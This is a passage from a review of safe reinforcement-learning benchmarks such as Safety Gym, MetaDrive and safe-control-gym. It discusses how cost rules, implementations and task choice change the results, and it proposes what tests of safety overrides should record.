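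Their rules also place every agent that meets the budget above every agent that exceeds it. A robot that never moves therefore outranks one that completes its task at a cost of 26. In the experiments, PPO with an adjustable penalty kept the four-legged robots' average cost close to the budget, but its average return was zero to two decimal places. On one of Safety-Gymnasium's walking tasks, the same algorithm had a cost of exactly zero but earned 5% of the unconstrained reward.

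Learned critics need examples of failure, and none of the five papers provides a standard set. Li and colleagues released 36,000 steps of human driving in MetaDrive, but the drivers reached their destination 97% of the time. Such data are more useful for imitation, or for training an expert that takes over, than for teaching a critic where danger begins. Researchers who test a critic therefore have to produce their own failures, and the comparison depends on whether those failures count as training violations. Recovery RL, for example, left them out of its published ratio.

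Ending the episode at a violation also limits what a recovery policy can achieve. If the episode continues, as in MetaDrive, a car that gets away from the barrier after 5 steps incurs a tenth of the cost of one that scrapes along it for 50. If contact ends the episode, both cars get the same score, and a recovery policy helps only if it acts before contact. Safety agents that look only one step ahead have an advantage when a last-moment correction can avert the danger, as with the catastrophes in the Atari experiments.

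### Published critiques

Ji and colleagues object to Safety Gym's yes-or-no costs. A robot receives the same cost whether it nudges a vase or sends it flying. It also receives the same cost for breaking two rules in one step as for breaking one, because the default total is either 0 or 1. A learner could use the information these costs leave out. But to grade the harm, designers would have to decide how many nudged vases are as bad as one hard collision, and separate costs were meant to avoid that kind of guess. Safety Gym lets designers change its cost functions, so the criticism applies to the default settings that most comparisons share.

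They also found that one of Safety Gym's two simulated distance sensors could not detect low objects. That sensor was not the default, so the fault probably affected few published results.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review of safe control and safe reinforcement learning, identifies limited access to prior knowledge as the main gap in earlier safety environments. None offered a common interface for both fields that also let methods use what engineers already know about a robot. The review recommends reporting how much data each method needs, and its authors created safe-control-gym to make such comparisons possible. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers safe-control-gym more suitable than Safety Gym for research on moving from simulation to real robots because safe-control-gym can simulate imperfect hardware.

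All these environments leave out a great deal. MetaDrive's generated roads have no pedestrians or cyclists, so a car can score perfectly without ever having to yield to one. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks do not cover the constraints that matter when people and machines work together, and that results may not transfer to complex real applications.

Li and colleagues varied the number of training roads and found that policies trained on only a few had high costs on new roads, even when their training costs were low. In their main test, which also used unfamiliar roads, all five methods that learned by driving exceeded the budget of 1, with average costs between 1.71 and 3.38. Only a method that imitated human driving met the budget, and it reached its destination 1% of the time.

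### Rankings that change with the task

Few studies test the same overrides on several benchmarks, but some constrained learners appear in many benchmarks. Ray and colleagues found that constrained policy optimisation usually exceeded the safety limit in Safety Gym, while PPO and TRPO with adjustable penalties stayed within it fairly reliably. Achiam and colleagues reported the opposite on earlier tasks. Ray and colleagues suspect that their own environments were harder and that approximation errors mattered more. They also left out a learned failure predictor that Achiam and colleagues used.

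Ji and colleagues' results show a reversal within a single suite. For each algorithm, the table counts the tasks on which the finished policy exceeded the budget of 25, using only the easier version of each navigation task.

| Algorithm | Navigation tasks over budget | Speed-limit tasks over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 12 of 20 | 0 of 6 |
| PPO with adjustable penalty | 6 of 20 | 1 of 6 |

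A researcher might choose constrained policy optimisation after testing only the running robots, but would choose the penalty after testing only navigation. In MetaDrive the two had similar costs, 1.71 and 1.82, but the car reached its destination in 21% of episodes with constrained policy optimisation and in 48% with the penalty. Six speed-limit tasks are too few to rank the methods in general, but the contrast shows that a result from one family of tasks is a poor guide to another.

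Scores can differ just as much between implementations of the same algorithm. Ji and colleagues compared their version of the constrained learner FOCOPS with its inventors' code. In a task where a car has to reach goals, their version's cost was 0.93 times the budget and the original's was 2.45 times. When the car had to press buttons, the figures were 1.21 and 6.02. The original also earned more reward in both tasks, so the two versions traded off reward and safety differently. A new override method may therefore beat FOCOPS because of which implementation it was compared with.

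Papers that use the same benchmark can apply different rules. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) uses MetaDrive but adds a cost of 1 for leaving the road and doubles the traffic density. *SafeDreamer* (2023) also adds a cost for leaving the road, and it trains and tests on the same road, changing only the positions of the other vehicles. It reports that the car always arrived, at a cost of 2.2 per episode. In the original MetaDrive tests, SAC with an adjustable penalty arrived in 71% of episodes, at a cost of 1.90. These scores don't show which car crashed more often, because part of the cost in *SafeDreamer* may come from leaving the road, or which drove better in general, because the car in *SafeDreamer* already knew the road. Peng and colleagues chose MetaDrive over Safety Gym because it can keep training and test scenes separate.

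Software updates can change results too. Li and colleagues note that their scores for traffic with several learning cars differ from those in an earlier paper because MetaDrive had changed since then.

*SafeRL-Kit* comes closest to a common test of overrides. It implements Recovery RL, a safety layer and several constrained learners in one software framework and runs them on driving tasks. *GUARD* (2023) builds on *SafeRL-Kit* and Safety Gym, and argues that a benchmark needs to run different algorithms on one platform under controlled conditions. A shared platform removes differences in code, but some safety agents still start with a correct model while others have to crash to learn.

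### What a fair test of an override should record

None of the five papers includes the number of overrides in its standard results. Suppose two safety agents both prevent every violation in a million steps, but one overrides the task agent 2,000 times and the other 900,000 times. All five benchmarks would give them the same safety score, although the second agent chooses almost all the actions. The reward may reveal the difference, but not if the backup policy is good at the task. A report should therefore give the number of separate interventions and the share of steps under the safety agent's control, and show how both change during training.

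An evaluation should also estimate how many overrides were necessary. In a simulator, researchers can save the state at the moment of an override and restart from it many times, each time executing the proposed action and then letting the backup policy take over. If 2 of 100 runs lead to a violation, the proposed action added little risk, unless the backup policy would have done even better from the start. If 95 do, and the backup policy alone would have avoided nearly all of those violations, the override was justified. Repeating the procedure on a sample of permitted actions would reveal dangers that the safety agent missed.

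Researchers should report the safety agent's prior knowledge separately. For a computed shield, that means the source of the model and the errors they found in it. For a learned supervisor, it means the number of recorded failures and where they occurred, since 649 staged contacts with plastic obstacles are different from 649 crashes on a road. For a human veto, it means the hours spent watching as well as the minutes spent in control. For an expert policy, it includes the crashes from the policy's own training. Where possible, the comparison methods should receive the same information, as most of them did in the Recovery RL tests.

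*Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes separate sets of measures for training and testing. A system with an override needs at least two tests after training, one with the safety agent and one without it, because a task agent that has learned to rely on the safety agent can look as good in the first test as one that has learned to act safely itself. A third test with the backup policy alone would show whether the task agent contributes anything.

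The most useful record of violations lists each event's episode, starting step, duration and some measure of severity, such as the speed at impact. Anyone can then apply a different rule to the same data, as with the driving log above. The list also prevents the common statistical mistake of treating each step as independent evidence. The log's 1,000 steps recorded as violations come from only 20 accidents. If the episodes are independent, the true share of episodes with an accident could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.1%. A competing system with 15 accidents in the same number of episodes would not be demonstrably safer.

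Finally, the test should include conditions that the safety agent was not built for, such as a heavier robot, a delayed sensor or an unfamiliar road. Safe-control-gym and MetaDrive already include some of these. A shield that allows no risk can prevent every violation while its model is correct, but that result is little evidence of how well the shield would work on a car with worn brakes.
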